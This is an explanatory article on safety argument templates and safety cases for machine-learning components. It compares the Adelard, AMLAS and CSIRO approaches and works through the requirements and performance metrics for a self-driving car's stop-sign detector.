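# Safety argument templates for machine-learning components: training, delivery, updates and static analysis

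## What is a safety argument template, and why does machine learning need its own?

A safety argument template is a reusable outline of an argument that a system is safe enough. It sets out the claims engineers must make, how those claims depend on one another and what kind of evidence must support the lowest-level claims, and it leaves blanks for the facts of a particular system. Once engineers fill in the blanks and attach the evidence, the template becomes part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for a delivery van on dry suburban streets does not show that the same van is safe on a mountain road in snow. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance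 of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data, together with the software that runs it. Two groups have published full sets of templates for such components. Adelard, a London safety firm, wrote one set for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, published as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method with a template for each stage.

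Paterson and colleagues explain their method using a self-driving car's stop-sign detector as an example. The detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds in each camera frame. A separate decision component collects these results over many frames before it applies the brakes. If the detector misses a sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The car may also brake for no reason if the detector "detects" a sign that isn't there, and the driver behind may run into it.

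### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Adelard templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claims. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) says its sources include the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several claims to a broader one. Drawn as a diagram, these parts form a tree with one top claim and evidence at the leaves.

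Engineers can join these elements in any way they like, which makes cases hard to write and harder to review. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) therefore studied the structure of real cases and derived five standard steps, the CAE blocks, in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*. All five are useful for the stop-sign detector.

Its top claim might be that the detector is safe enough for this car on public roads. That is too vague for any test report to support or refute. A *concretion* gives part of a claim a more exact meaning. Paterson and colleagues, for example, require the detector to find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres, and they also set limits on reporting signs that aren't there and on misplacing real ones. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, so the 95% claim might become separate claims for daylight, darkness, rain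 and fog. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. If the developers tested the network on a workstation but the car carries a compressed copy, the claim about the copy has to rest on a claim about the original. *Calculation or proof* derives one value from others. If the detector misses a sign in 5% of frames, and the car gets ten frames of each sign, multiplication gives a chance of about one in ten trillion that it misses the sign in all ten.

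The fifth block, *evidence incorporation*, ties a claim directly to evidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say this claim should state only what was measured, for instance that the detector found the sign in 96% of a named set of test images. A further step, usually a substitution, goes from the measured claim to a more useful one, for instance that the detector will find at least 95% of stop signs on the road. For an ML component, most of the difficulty is in justifying that step.

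Anyone who distrusted the one-in-ten-trillion figure was right to. The multiplication holds only if a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, and the fog or the overhanging branch that hides a sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next. A condition of this sort is a side claim, a claim that justifies a step of reasoning. Each block can have one. When engineers decompose a claim over a list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby expect a side claim that the list contains every hazard and that the argument considers them in combination as well as singly; evidence of a diligent hazard analysis by an accepted method might support it. In logical form,

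(side claim ∧ sub-claims) ⊃ parent claim,

which reads: if the side claim and all the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. A step that meets this standard is deductive. If the sub-claims merely make the parent likely, the step is inductive, and Bloomfield and Rushby suspect it of hiding a missing sub-claim or a plain fallacy.

Side claims are also easy to leave out of a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from the diagrams in the Adelard templates to save space, but warn that a real application would have to state and justify them. A user who copies only a diagram may therefore miss conditions on which the argument depends.

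### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, trial drives in which the detector missed every third sign against a low sun would be evidence that the 95% claim is false. An undercutting defeater challenges the support for a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether each result is correct. The developers' evidence for the oracle is that they validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation, however extensive, doesn't show that the oracle is sound for the changed requirements, although it may well be.

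Some authors draw a finer distinction. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses "undermining" for doubts about the evidence and reserves "undercutting" for doubts about the inference from evidence to claim. Wrongly labelled test images would then undermine the 95% claim, while correctly labelled images taken only on sunny days would undercut it. The distinction helps whoever has to repair the case, because the first fault calls for new labels and the second for new images or a narrower claim.

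Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, let a reviewer attach a defeater to any part of an argument, even if the defeater is only a suspicion that something is missing. In their example, a reviewer challenges a side claim on the grounds that the decomposition overlooks some cases. (The list of conditions above for the stop-sign detector, for instance, omits snow.) Until someone investigates the defeater, the part it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that part, up to the top claim. If the defeater proves correct, the engineers must change the argument and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. If it proves mistaken, they can keep it on file for the next reviewer who has the same worry.

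This record-keeping can cover only the doubts that someone has found, and the 2024 report leaves systematic search to other work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a starting list drawn from publicly available safety cases, but user studies have not yet shown whether it helps reviewers. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumptions and severity. It emphasizes this most for dismissed defeaters, because a later reviewer can then audit the reason for the dismissal.

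### Goal Structuring Notation, and filling in the blanks

AMLAS uses a different notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a claim is called a goal, a reasoning step a strategy and an item of evidence a solution. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) treats the two notations as closely related, and its *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. GSN also has shapes for context, assumptions and justifications, which serve some of the purposes of side claims in CAE. AMLAS, for example, assumes that earlier safety work identified the right requirements for the component. In CAE that assumption would naturally be a side claim, and a reader would expect to see what supports it. GSN also has a counterpart to defeaters. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), from the Safety Critical Systems Club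 (SCSC), which maintains the standard, includes "dialectic" among the categories of change.

Engineers instantiate a template by filling its blanks with the facts and evidence of one system. In GSN, the blanks are in curly brackets. The top goal of AMLAS has a blank for the name of the ML component, followed by "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the stop-sign detector, an engineer writes "the object detection component" in the blank, then fills the surrounding context with references to documents that describe the car and its architecture, describe the roads and weather, and list the requirements. Some branches repeat once for each requirement. Others have a symbol that means "undeveloped", and the engineers still have to work out what support those claims need in their system.

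Templates differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. A legal form for a will needs only names and particulars because somebody has already done all the thinking, while a word-processor template takes care of the routine parts and leaves the hard ones to the writer. They place their own work nearer the second and call it scaffolding. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing in 2024 about conventional systems, hope for something closer to the will, with large parts of a case assembled from "pre-certified" sub-arguments on standard topics such as static analysis, the examination of code without executing it. The two ambitions are compatible, since a ready-made argument is possible only where engineers already agree why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim. They agree about several techniques for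 hand-written code, but mostly not about learned behaviour.

### Where arguments for ordinary software break down

In a safety argument for hand-written software, hazard analysis yields a safety requirement, designers refine it into a detailed specification, and programmers write code to match. A reviewer can trace these steps in either direction. For example, if the brakes must engage within a fixed time of a stop command, someone can point to the lines of code that do this and to the tests that exercise them. Bloomfield and Rushby even treat near-complete understanding of how a system works as the essence of justified confidence in it.

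Supervised learning removes the middle of the chain. Developers gather inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and attach a label *y* to each one. For the detector, the inputs are camera frames and the labels are boxes with names. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* gives the right label for every possible input, and they look for a function *h* that approximates it. In practice *h* is often a neural network, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The developers want the network to generalise, which means producing good outputs for frames that were not in the training set. One high-definition frame contains more than six million values, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of the frames a car could encounter.

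Nobody in this process writes down what a stop sign looks like, and developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write such a specification. Salay and colleagues ask in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" The training data must largely take the place of a specification, and Salay and Czarnecki explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) why they are a poor substitute. A training set is always incomplete, and even a representative one may contain too few dangerous cases, since these tend to be rare. The network may learn incidental details of the examples, and conditions may change after release so that the examples no longer represent them. Training also does not verify the network. It fits the network to the training set as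 closely as the model and learning algorithm allow, so agreement between the two is little evidence of how the network will perform on the road.

Engineers may lack the guidance they need to make up for this by specifying the data carefully. In a small interview study of people who build safety-critical ML, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for choosing training data. Six described missing requirements on the variety of the data and missing criteria for when a data set is complete.

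Machine learning also makes requirements harder to trace. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey written with aviation in mind, argues that a trained algorithm is a mathematical expression of weights and biases that nobody can trace to a higher-level functional requirement. In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues allow that a requirement may trace to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data, but hardly to anything smaller. The difference matters little to a reviewer, because an engineer asked which part of the detector meets the 95% requirement can still point only to the whole network or the training photographs. If the detector fails, there is no faulty line of code to find, and even if it passes, nobody can rule out by reading the weights that training has also produced behaviour no one asked for.

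The upper part of the chain still applies to ML components. Salay and colleagues observe that engineers can still state a component's high-level requirements completely and trace them to hazards, and that they can write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. AMLAS takes the same approach and treats data as an encoding of the component's specification. An argument for an ML component thus runs from hazards to component requirements, then to data requirements, and finally to the trained model's measured behaviour. This chain is weaker than the old one because a set of images can satisfy every written requirement and still lack an important scene.

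### From planning to update

The evidence for such an argument accumulates over the life of the component. The Adelard templates split the top level of the safety case by time, into a claim that the system meets its requirements at deployment and a claim that it will continue to meet them. AMLAS follows development more closely, until the model enters the working system. Together, the two cover five stages.

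| Stage | What the team does | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Analyses hazards, describes the setting and derives requirements that a model can meet measurably | Hazard analysis; system and environment descriptions; results of expert review or simulation of the requirements |
| Training | Specifies, collects and labels data; trains and compares candidate models | Justification of the data requirements; a log of how the team produced the data; results of checks on the data; scores on internal test data |
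| Testing | Tries the chosen model on verification data kept apart from its developers, and in simulated and real trials | Verification results; trial records |
| Delivery | Installs the model on the device and connects it to the rest of the system | Tests of the integrated system; static analysis of the surrounding code |
| Update | Changes the model, the data or the software after release | Reasons for judging the change adequate; records that the team built and installed it correctly |

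Teams may not work through the stages strictly in the table's order. Paterson and colleagues expect results from one stage to send a team back to an earlier one, and they expect safety work to continue alongside development, not follow it. If the detector fails its tests in fog, the team may have to revise the requirement for fog, photograph more signs in fog and train again. The existing test results would then apply to a model the team no longer plans to use.

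## What do the published templates contain, and can a template mislead?

The Adelard templates cover an entire autonomous system, including its ML component, while AMLAS covers only the component but in much more detail. The two groups also differ on how much of the reasoning a template should supply and how much it should leave to its users. This difference is relevant to an old complaint that engineers can complete a safety case without finding out whether the system is safe.

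### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield and colleagues had two machines in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass and a surveillance drone. Both have only passive defences, such as armour, so safety seldom conflicts with military need. They call these use cases "rather modest" and explain that the safety of ML-based systems is still hard to justify. In June and July 2020 they held two workshops where staff from the MOD and Dstl, with outside experts from the United States and Germany, looked for defeaters. They incorporated the results into the templates.

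The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues define this as meeting its safety requirements well enough for the duty holders, the people answerable for the risk, to sign it off. That usually involves showing that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the team has adopted every further control it practicably could.

This definition replaces a claim about safety with a claim about requirements, so it needs a side claim that the requirements capture all the behaviour that safety depends on. For instance, if the stop-sign requirements left out false alarms, a car could meet them all and still brake for no reason. The next level down splits the argument by time, between deployment and the future. Many UK defence projects already divide their safety cases similarly. Part 1 sets out the requirements, Part 2 argues that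 the design is safe, and Part 3 argues that the system stays safe in service.

Five templates develop parts of this argument. The requirements template supports the side claim with an argument that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. All three properties matter because a set of valid requirements can still omit a hazard. The hazard-analysis template covers the inputs to the analysis (the criteria for judging risk, the method, the competence of the staff) and its outputs (accident scenarios, their causes and possible controls).

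The monitor template is for a system in which separate checks, called guards, monitor the ML component and trigger a safe response. It contains claims about the component, the guards and the recovery action, and a side claim that together they deliver the required safety property. The sensor template concerns the ML component itself. The change template supports the claim about the future with three claims, which are that the people concerned have agreed on adequate changes, that the team implements and installs them correctly, and that the organisation has adequate arrangements for managing change.

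The sensor template most closely matches the stop-sign detector. It first sets aside whatever engineers can test by ordinary means, such as the camera's tolerance of heat and damp. Two branches then support the remaining claim, that the ML component recognises objects as required. The development branch contains claims that the algorithm suits the task, the data are adequate, the training process was sound, and the tools and software platform are trustworthy. The trials branch contains claims about how the sensor performed in simulation and in the real world. Development evidence gives an initial degree of belief that the sensor works, and the trial results then confirm or revise it.

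Suppose the detector's developers can show good data and careful training, and the detector then completes a long run of test drives without a dangerous miss. Together, the two results should justify more confidence than either would alone, but how much more depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason. If nobody on the team thought of the hand-held stop signs that road workers use, the training set and the test plan will probably both lack them. The rule for combining the branches therefore needs its own side claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as "extremely important and technically challenging". They suggest a conservative form of Bayesian statistics for it.

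The authors acknowledge some large gaps in the set, which doesn't fully cover the role of human operators or the platform on which a model runs. They call the platform an important issue and list static analysis among the evidence it would involve.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS builds on earlier work at York, where Tim Kelly and John McDermid developed the idea of recording a reusable safety argument in GSN in the 1990s. A later survey of the ML life cycle, by Rob Ashmore and members of the York group, identified four properties that data should have: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Paterson and colleagues name that survey as the initial basis for AMLAS, and the four properties are now four branches of its data template.

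The method has 18 numbered activities, which use or produce 36 lettered items. Most items are documents, and the rest include the data sets and the model. In the last activity of every stage, engineers fill in that stage's template with the items they now have.

| Stage | Main claim of its template | What fills the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the allocated requirements |
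| 2. Requirements | Development of the model satisfies those allocated requirements | ML safety requirements, in terms that a team can measure on a model; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data requirements and a report justifying them; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model; a development log; internal test results |
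| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement | Results of tests and any formal verification; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements once installed | A log of deployment assumptions; the platform specification; a validation report; an integration test plan and its results |

The letters link the argument to the development activities behind it. Letter H, for example, marks the ML safety requirements. The team writes them in stage 2, derives data requirements from them in stage 3, compares candidate models with them in stage 4 and verifies the chosen model against them in stage 5. A reviewer who doubts a claim can look up the letter beside it to find the activity that produced the document.

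In AMLAS, the main argument runs from scoping to requirements to verification, with deployment as a separate branch. The data and learning templates attach to the side of this argument, where it names the data sets and the model, and give reasons for trusting both. The direct support for "the detector meets the 95% requirement" is therefore the verification result, and a good training process is a reason to trust the model that produced it. In the Adelard sensor template, by contrast, development is one of the two main supports.

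AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. It also takes the system safety requirements as given, so Paterson and colleagues say that a team must combine it with guidance on the wider system. The Adelard requirements and hazard-analysis templates could help with this.

### How much should a template prescribe?

The two sets of templates differ more importantly in how much they prescribe than in notation. For example, the Adelard template splits the claim that the training process was good enough into claims that someone defined an adequate process, that competent staff followed it and that it produced the right results. The user decides which documents would show this. AMLAS names the document, the model development log, in which developers record each decision and the reason for it. The AMLAS learning template cites this log three times, for the type of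 model, the model's parameters and the development process.

Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates and two other proposals for giving no guidance on how to link safety work and ML development to the structure of the safety case. The criticism is largely fair. Bloomfield and colleagues list suitable kinds of evidence for most claims, but they seldom say which development activity should produce the evidence, or when. A team that discovers after training that it needed a record of its labelling decisions may be unable to reconstruct one. However, Paterson and colleagues' account of the Adelard work is incomplete. It mentions the requirements and the safety monitor but omits the sensor template, which contains claims about data, training and retraining.

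Bloomfield and colleagues might answer that they left the gap on purpose. They want their scaffolding to help users "develop and communicate their understanding", and they judge a template partly by whether it stops users from thinking beyond it. They write that "there is nothing remarkable in the structure" of the guards template, because the substance is in the reasoning that justifies it.

Each approach has a typical way of failing. An inexperienced team may not know what to build on the Adelard scaffolding. A team using AMLAS may produce every listed document and assume it has finished. For example, a development log can be used as evidence for three claims even if the reasons recorded in it are poor. Paterson and colleagues suggest arguing separately that the documents describing the system and its setting are good enough, but they leave these arguments out of the scoping diagram to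 keep it clear.

### The CSIRO library

The newer *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers engineers reusable components for building safety cases. The team, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. They call the Adelard set influential but think that earlier templates cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence. They focus mainly on generative AI and AI agents, though much of the classification also fits a camera-based detector.

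The templates cover three kinds of safety claim. The first says that a system is safe, either outright or by comparison, for instance that a new detector is at least as safe as the old one. The second claims safety only under stated conditions, such as on mapped roads in daylight. The third relies on something the system cannot do, for example that a stop-sign detector cannot apply the brakes by itself.

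Lee and colleagues sort safety arguments into six categories, which overlap because one argument often fits two of them. An argument may show that layers of protection together meet the safety criteria, that the system does no worse than a comparator, that its estimated risk is below a threshold, or that limits on its abilities hold. It may also explain the cause of a past failure and show that the cause has been removed, or appeal to compliance with a standard. The seven kinds of evidence range from tests and expert judgement to operational records, and static analysis falls under formal methods.

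The classification is useful because different kinds of claim need different support. A comparison between two detectors requires a fair comparator and a statistical test. A claim that the detector works only in daylight requires evidence that something will stop the car from relying on it at night. Lee and colleagues therefore want every completed template to include its comparators or thresholds, its criteria for good evidence and the events after which a team must check the claim again.

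### Who requires a safety argument?

UL 4600 is the central standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a claim-based safety case. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the principles, techniques and processes for building and evaluating a safety argument. Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which list matters that a design team should consider.

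Other authors have built templates on top of it. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) published the first nine levels of an argument that their company, Edge Case Research, developed with the vehicle industry. The top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for the conditions it is meant to drive in. Like the Adelard case, the argument separates safe design from safety in operation. It adds a third branch about the organisation, on the grounds that a reader needs some reason to trust the people who wrote the rest. That branch covers, among other things, the temptation to set low targets for quality at release, expecting later updates to fix the bugs.

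ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification for AI, chiefly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim". The British standards body BSI has published a worked example for an ML object detector, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which follows the safety life cycle towards an assurance argument.

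These documents add to older vehicle standards. Wagner and Carlan note that ISO 26262 already calls for a safety case that brings together the documents from a system's safety life cycle. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that cars with higher levels of automation need more than ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a function that works as designed but not well enough. It proposes adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

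In the Adelard top claim, sign-off by duty holders follows UK Defence Standard 00-056. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2017 issue. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported guidance from Dstl and the National Health Service in England, as well as the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

### The case against templates

The best-known failure of a safety case, which did not involve machine learning, concerned a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues more generally that people asked to argue that a system is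 safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. To counter this confirmation bias, Leveson proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Paterson and colleagues accept that reusing a template's argument inappropriately can have "potentially dangerous outcomes". As a safeguard, their templates contain blanks that each team must fill with its own facts. This prevents a team from leaving another car's name in the document, but the team may still copy reasoning that was written for that car.

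The 80-metre range in the stop-sign requirement shows how that could happen. The right range depends on the car's speed and braking. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs *v*²/(2 × 2) metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. The stopping distance is 72 metres at 17 metres per second (about 60 km/h), so a range of 80 metres is enough, but it is 100 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A team building the faster car could copy the 80-metre figure, train a detector that meets it and complete every template, and the car might still detect a stop sign too late to stop gently.

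People can also use a completed template as an argument for safety. One form in the CSIRO library has two premises: the system complies with our safety framework, and no system that complies with it poses an unacceptable risk. The conclusion that this system poses no unacceptable risk follows logically, but the second premise needs a record of success that frameworks for ML do not yet have. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2021 that the few standards for autonomous and ML-based systems were mostly unproven in practice, and that doubts could remain even after full compliance. Similarly, in the scope of UL 4600, UL describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and expects design teams to add items to the lists of prompts.

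There is some evidence that authors adopt the form of a safety case without its substance. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often relied on a baseline that nobody had shown to be safe. Many cases did not say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. Most of the studies are journal articles, conference papers and preprints, so the figures describe how researchers write about safety cases more than how regulated companies prepare them. Lee and colleagues also use the findings to argue for their own library. Even so, missing thresholds are what one would expect if people filled in a structure without asking what would count as failure.

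### Do defeaters and counter-cases help?

Bloomfield and colleagues respond to the charge of bias by making doubt part of the template. They list personal bias as a possible source of doubt and suggest developing a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim. For the stop-sign detector, a second team might argue that the car cannot stop in time and look for speeds and road surfaces at which this is true. That team would have a reason to check the 80-metre figure, which the first team might never question. Leveson recommends something similar, but she would start with the attempt to refute the claim, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues add it to the safety case.

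In the basic Adelard pattern, engineers start with a claim held at some level of confidence, *c*₁, list its defeaters, judge how much doubt these add, and arrive at a revised confidence, *c*₂. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of *c*₂ "very much a research topic". In many cases engineers deal with each defeater until they judge that it no longer matters, which leaves *c*₂ effectively equal to *c*₁. This can bring back the bias that the exercise was meant to correct, because a team that wants to finish may find its own answers convincing. The study does not cover methods for reducing such bias. It does show that a defeater can remain in the diagram, as in one example from the change template, where the evidence from re-verifying a changed ML component may not be enough to remove a doubt.

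The workshops supply most of the direct evidence on how well defeaters work in this setting, and that evidence is thin. For the requirements template alone, Bloomfield and colleagues list 18 defeaters with possible remedies. They found that the overall case already covered all of them somewhere, which they take as some assurance that its structure is sound. But the participants were reviewing parts of the templates, which may have steered them towards subjects the case already covered. Bloomfield and colleagues also report no comparison with reviewers who worked without defeaters, so the workshops show that experts can produce relevant doubts, but not whether they catch more faults that way.

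A hurried team may also be tempted to copy a ready-made list of defeaters, especially one that includes answers. Four of the 18 entries offer the same remedy, an agile development process that keeps revising the requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues expect each team to search for its own defeaters, but describe a detailed process for doing so as "an ongoing research issue".

Other safeguards depend less on the authors doubting themselves. AMLAS includes a claim that verification is independent of development, and Paterson and colleagues want the verification data gathered with an "adversarial mindset". Separate testers are more likely to find that a detector fails in fog, but they might miss the copied range, because they test the model against its existing requirements and the detector would pass at 80 metres.

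Wagner and Carlan attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their framework. These are measurements, such as rates of near hits or traffic violations, that reveal when a claim may be false. If cars repeatedly overshot stop lines, this would show that the copied figure was wrong, even if its authors believed it. Simulation and test-track driving might reveal the error before release if the tests included the faster approach. Otherwise, the first warning would come from cars already on public roads.

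## What has to be settled before training begins?

A team should derive several figures, including the 80-metre range, before it trains a detector, because they determine which images to collect and which test results count as a pass. The planning evidence covers the component's role in the car, its operating conditions, the hazards it can contribute to, its safety requirements, and the plan for showing that it meets them.

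### From hazards to requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the original AMLAS manual (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), starts with requirements that would apply whatever technology did the job. These depend heavily on the rest of the system. If the car also has a reliable map of stop signs, the detector's requirement can be less demanding. A human supervisor may have the same effect, but the team must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

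The operational design domain (ODD) describes the operating conditions for which engineers designed the car: the roads, weather and speeds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety guarantees do not hold outside the ODD. A vague ODD therefore makes it unclear when those guarantees apply.

The detector can contribute to an accident by missing a sign, reporting one that isn't there, or putting a real one in the wrong place. In the last case, a car on a motorway might stop for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it. Paterson and colleagues set one requirement for each hazard:

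- The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of a false stop sign on the route must be below 1% in each frame.
- The detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

To derive the first, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of signs in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision component's rules then determine how many frames must contain a detection. They describe these steps but publish only the resulting 95%, so readers cannot check it.

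*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives figures for a comparable system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows one lost warning in 1,000 flight hours. This target is lenient because the pilot should see the sign anyway. A fault tree, which divides the allowed failures among their possible causes, permits the sign detector's misses to cause four failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to two because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight.

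The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5% of images, the most that the stop-sign requirement allows, and that the misses are independent. If the system needs eight detections, it fails to confirm about 1.8 signs in 10,000, just inside Pai's limit. If it needs nine, it fails on about 22 in 10,000, eleven times the limit. Whether 95% is safe enough therefore depends on the confirmation rule. The independence assumption is doubtful. Pai notes that a trained network always produces the same output for the same image, so it will probably repeat its mistakes on a run of nearly identical ones.

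The false-sign requirement also depends on the decision component. At 30 frames a second, a rate just under 1% allows a false stop sign roughly every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the car ignores isolated detections. But waiting for several detections takes time, and the car that needed 72 metres to stop from 17 metres per second has only 8 metres of its 80-metre range left, or less than half a second, to confirm the sign.

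### Four tests for a requirement

In the Adelard requirements template, Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether requirements are well-defined, complete, valid and feasible. These tests apply to any engineering requirement, but each is harder to pass when the component is learned.

A well-defined requirement has one meaning, and someone can check whether the system meets it. The 95% requirement may apply to each sign separately or to all the frames pooled. Under the pooled reading, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty completely. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what its requirements specify. The gap widens when a component takes over a perceptual task that people perform without spelling out the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that a learned component meets a requirement without exception,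 so they recommend setting a clear threshold of acceptability.

Complete requirements cover every hazard the analysis found, as well as the relevant law and policy. A team can look for omissions with a HAZOP, a structured review in which experts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each output of a component. Applying "late" to the stop-sign example reveals a gap, because a detector could satisfy all three requirements and still take two seconds to process each frame. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a team cannot fully test timing on the model alone, because timing depends on the hardware. The timing requirement therefore belongs to the wider system, and the planning documents should record who is responsible for it.

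Requirements are valid if meeting them makes the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This is hard to show for a learned component, because its performance is measured as a score on a set of images, while the risk assessment needs a probability of harm. Misclassifications that count equally in the score can also have very different consequences. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph.

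It is difficult to judge in advance whether a requirement is feasible, because nobody knows how well a network will perform until it is trained. Results from similar tasks can help. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, that one team trained to find traffic lights. Even at its most permissive setting, it found only 88.9% of them. Another team gave its detector the expected location of each light, and it recognised 96% of red lights within 100 metres. These results suggest that extra information can make an otherwise unrealistic requirement achievable, but both are from before 2021, so a team planning now should look for newer ones.

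### What average precision leaves out

Paterson and colleagues next translate the three requirements into terms that developers can measure on a model. The main ML requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. A second requires the same score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

Average precision combines two simpler measures. Precision is the proportion of reported signs that are real, and recall is the proportion of real signs that the detector reports:

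precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives (real signs found), FP the number of false positives (false signs reported) and FN the number of false negatives (real signs missed). The detector gives each box a confidence value, and the developers choose a threshold below which the system ignores a box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as the area under a curve,

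AP ≈ ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*,

where *p*(*r*) is the best precision the detector can achieve with a recall of at least *r*.

A detector might make no false reports until it has found 90% of the signs, but be unable to find the rest at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. It passes the ML requirement but misses 10% of signs, twice what the safety requirement allows. Real detectors can behave much like this. The traffic-light detector that found at most 88.9% of lights had an average precision of 0.885, which is possible only if it made very few false reports before reaching that limit.

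Average precision is also a poor guide to the false-sign requirement, because precision depends on how common signs are in the test set. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 frames contain a stop sign, and the detector finds 95 of them and reports a false sign in 90 frames. It meets the 1% limit, but its precision is only 51%. If half the frames contained a sign and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 99%. A team could therefore make the same detector pass or fail by changing the mix of test images.

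The word "mean" is also ambiguous. Some teams average the score over several kinds of object. On COCO, a standard set of test images, the average is over several limits on how closely a predicted box must match the real one. The best detector on the COCO website when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote scored 0.588 on that average but 0.766 at the most lenient limit. The stop-sign requirement doesn't specify a limit.

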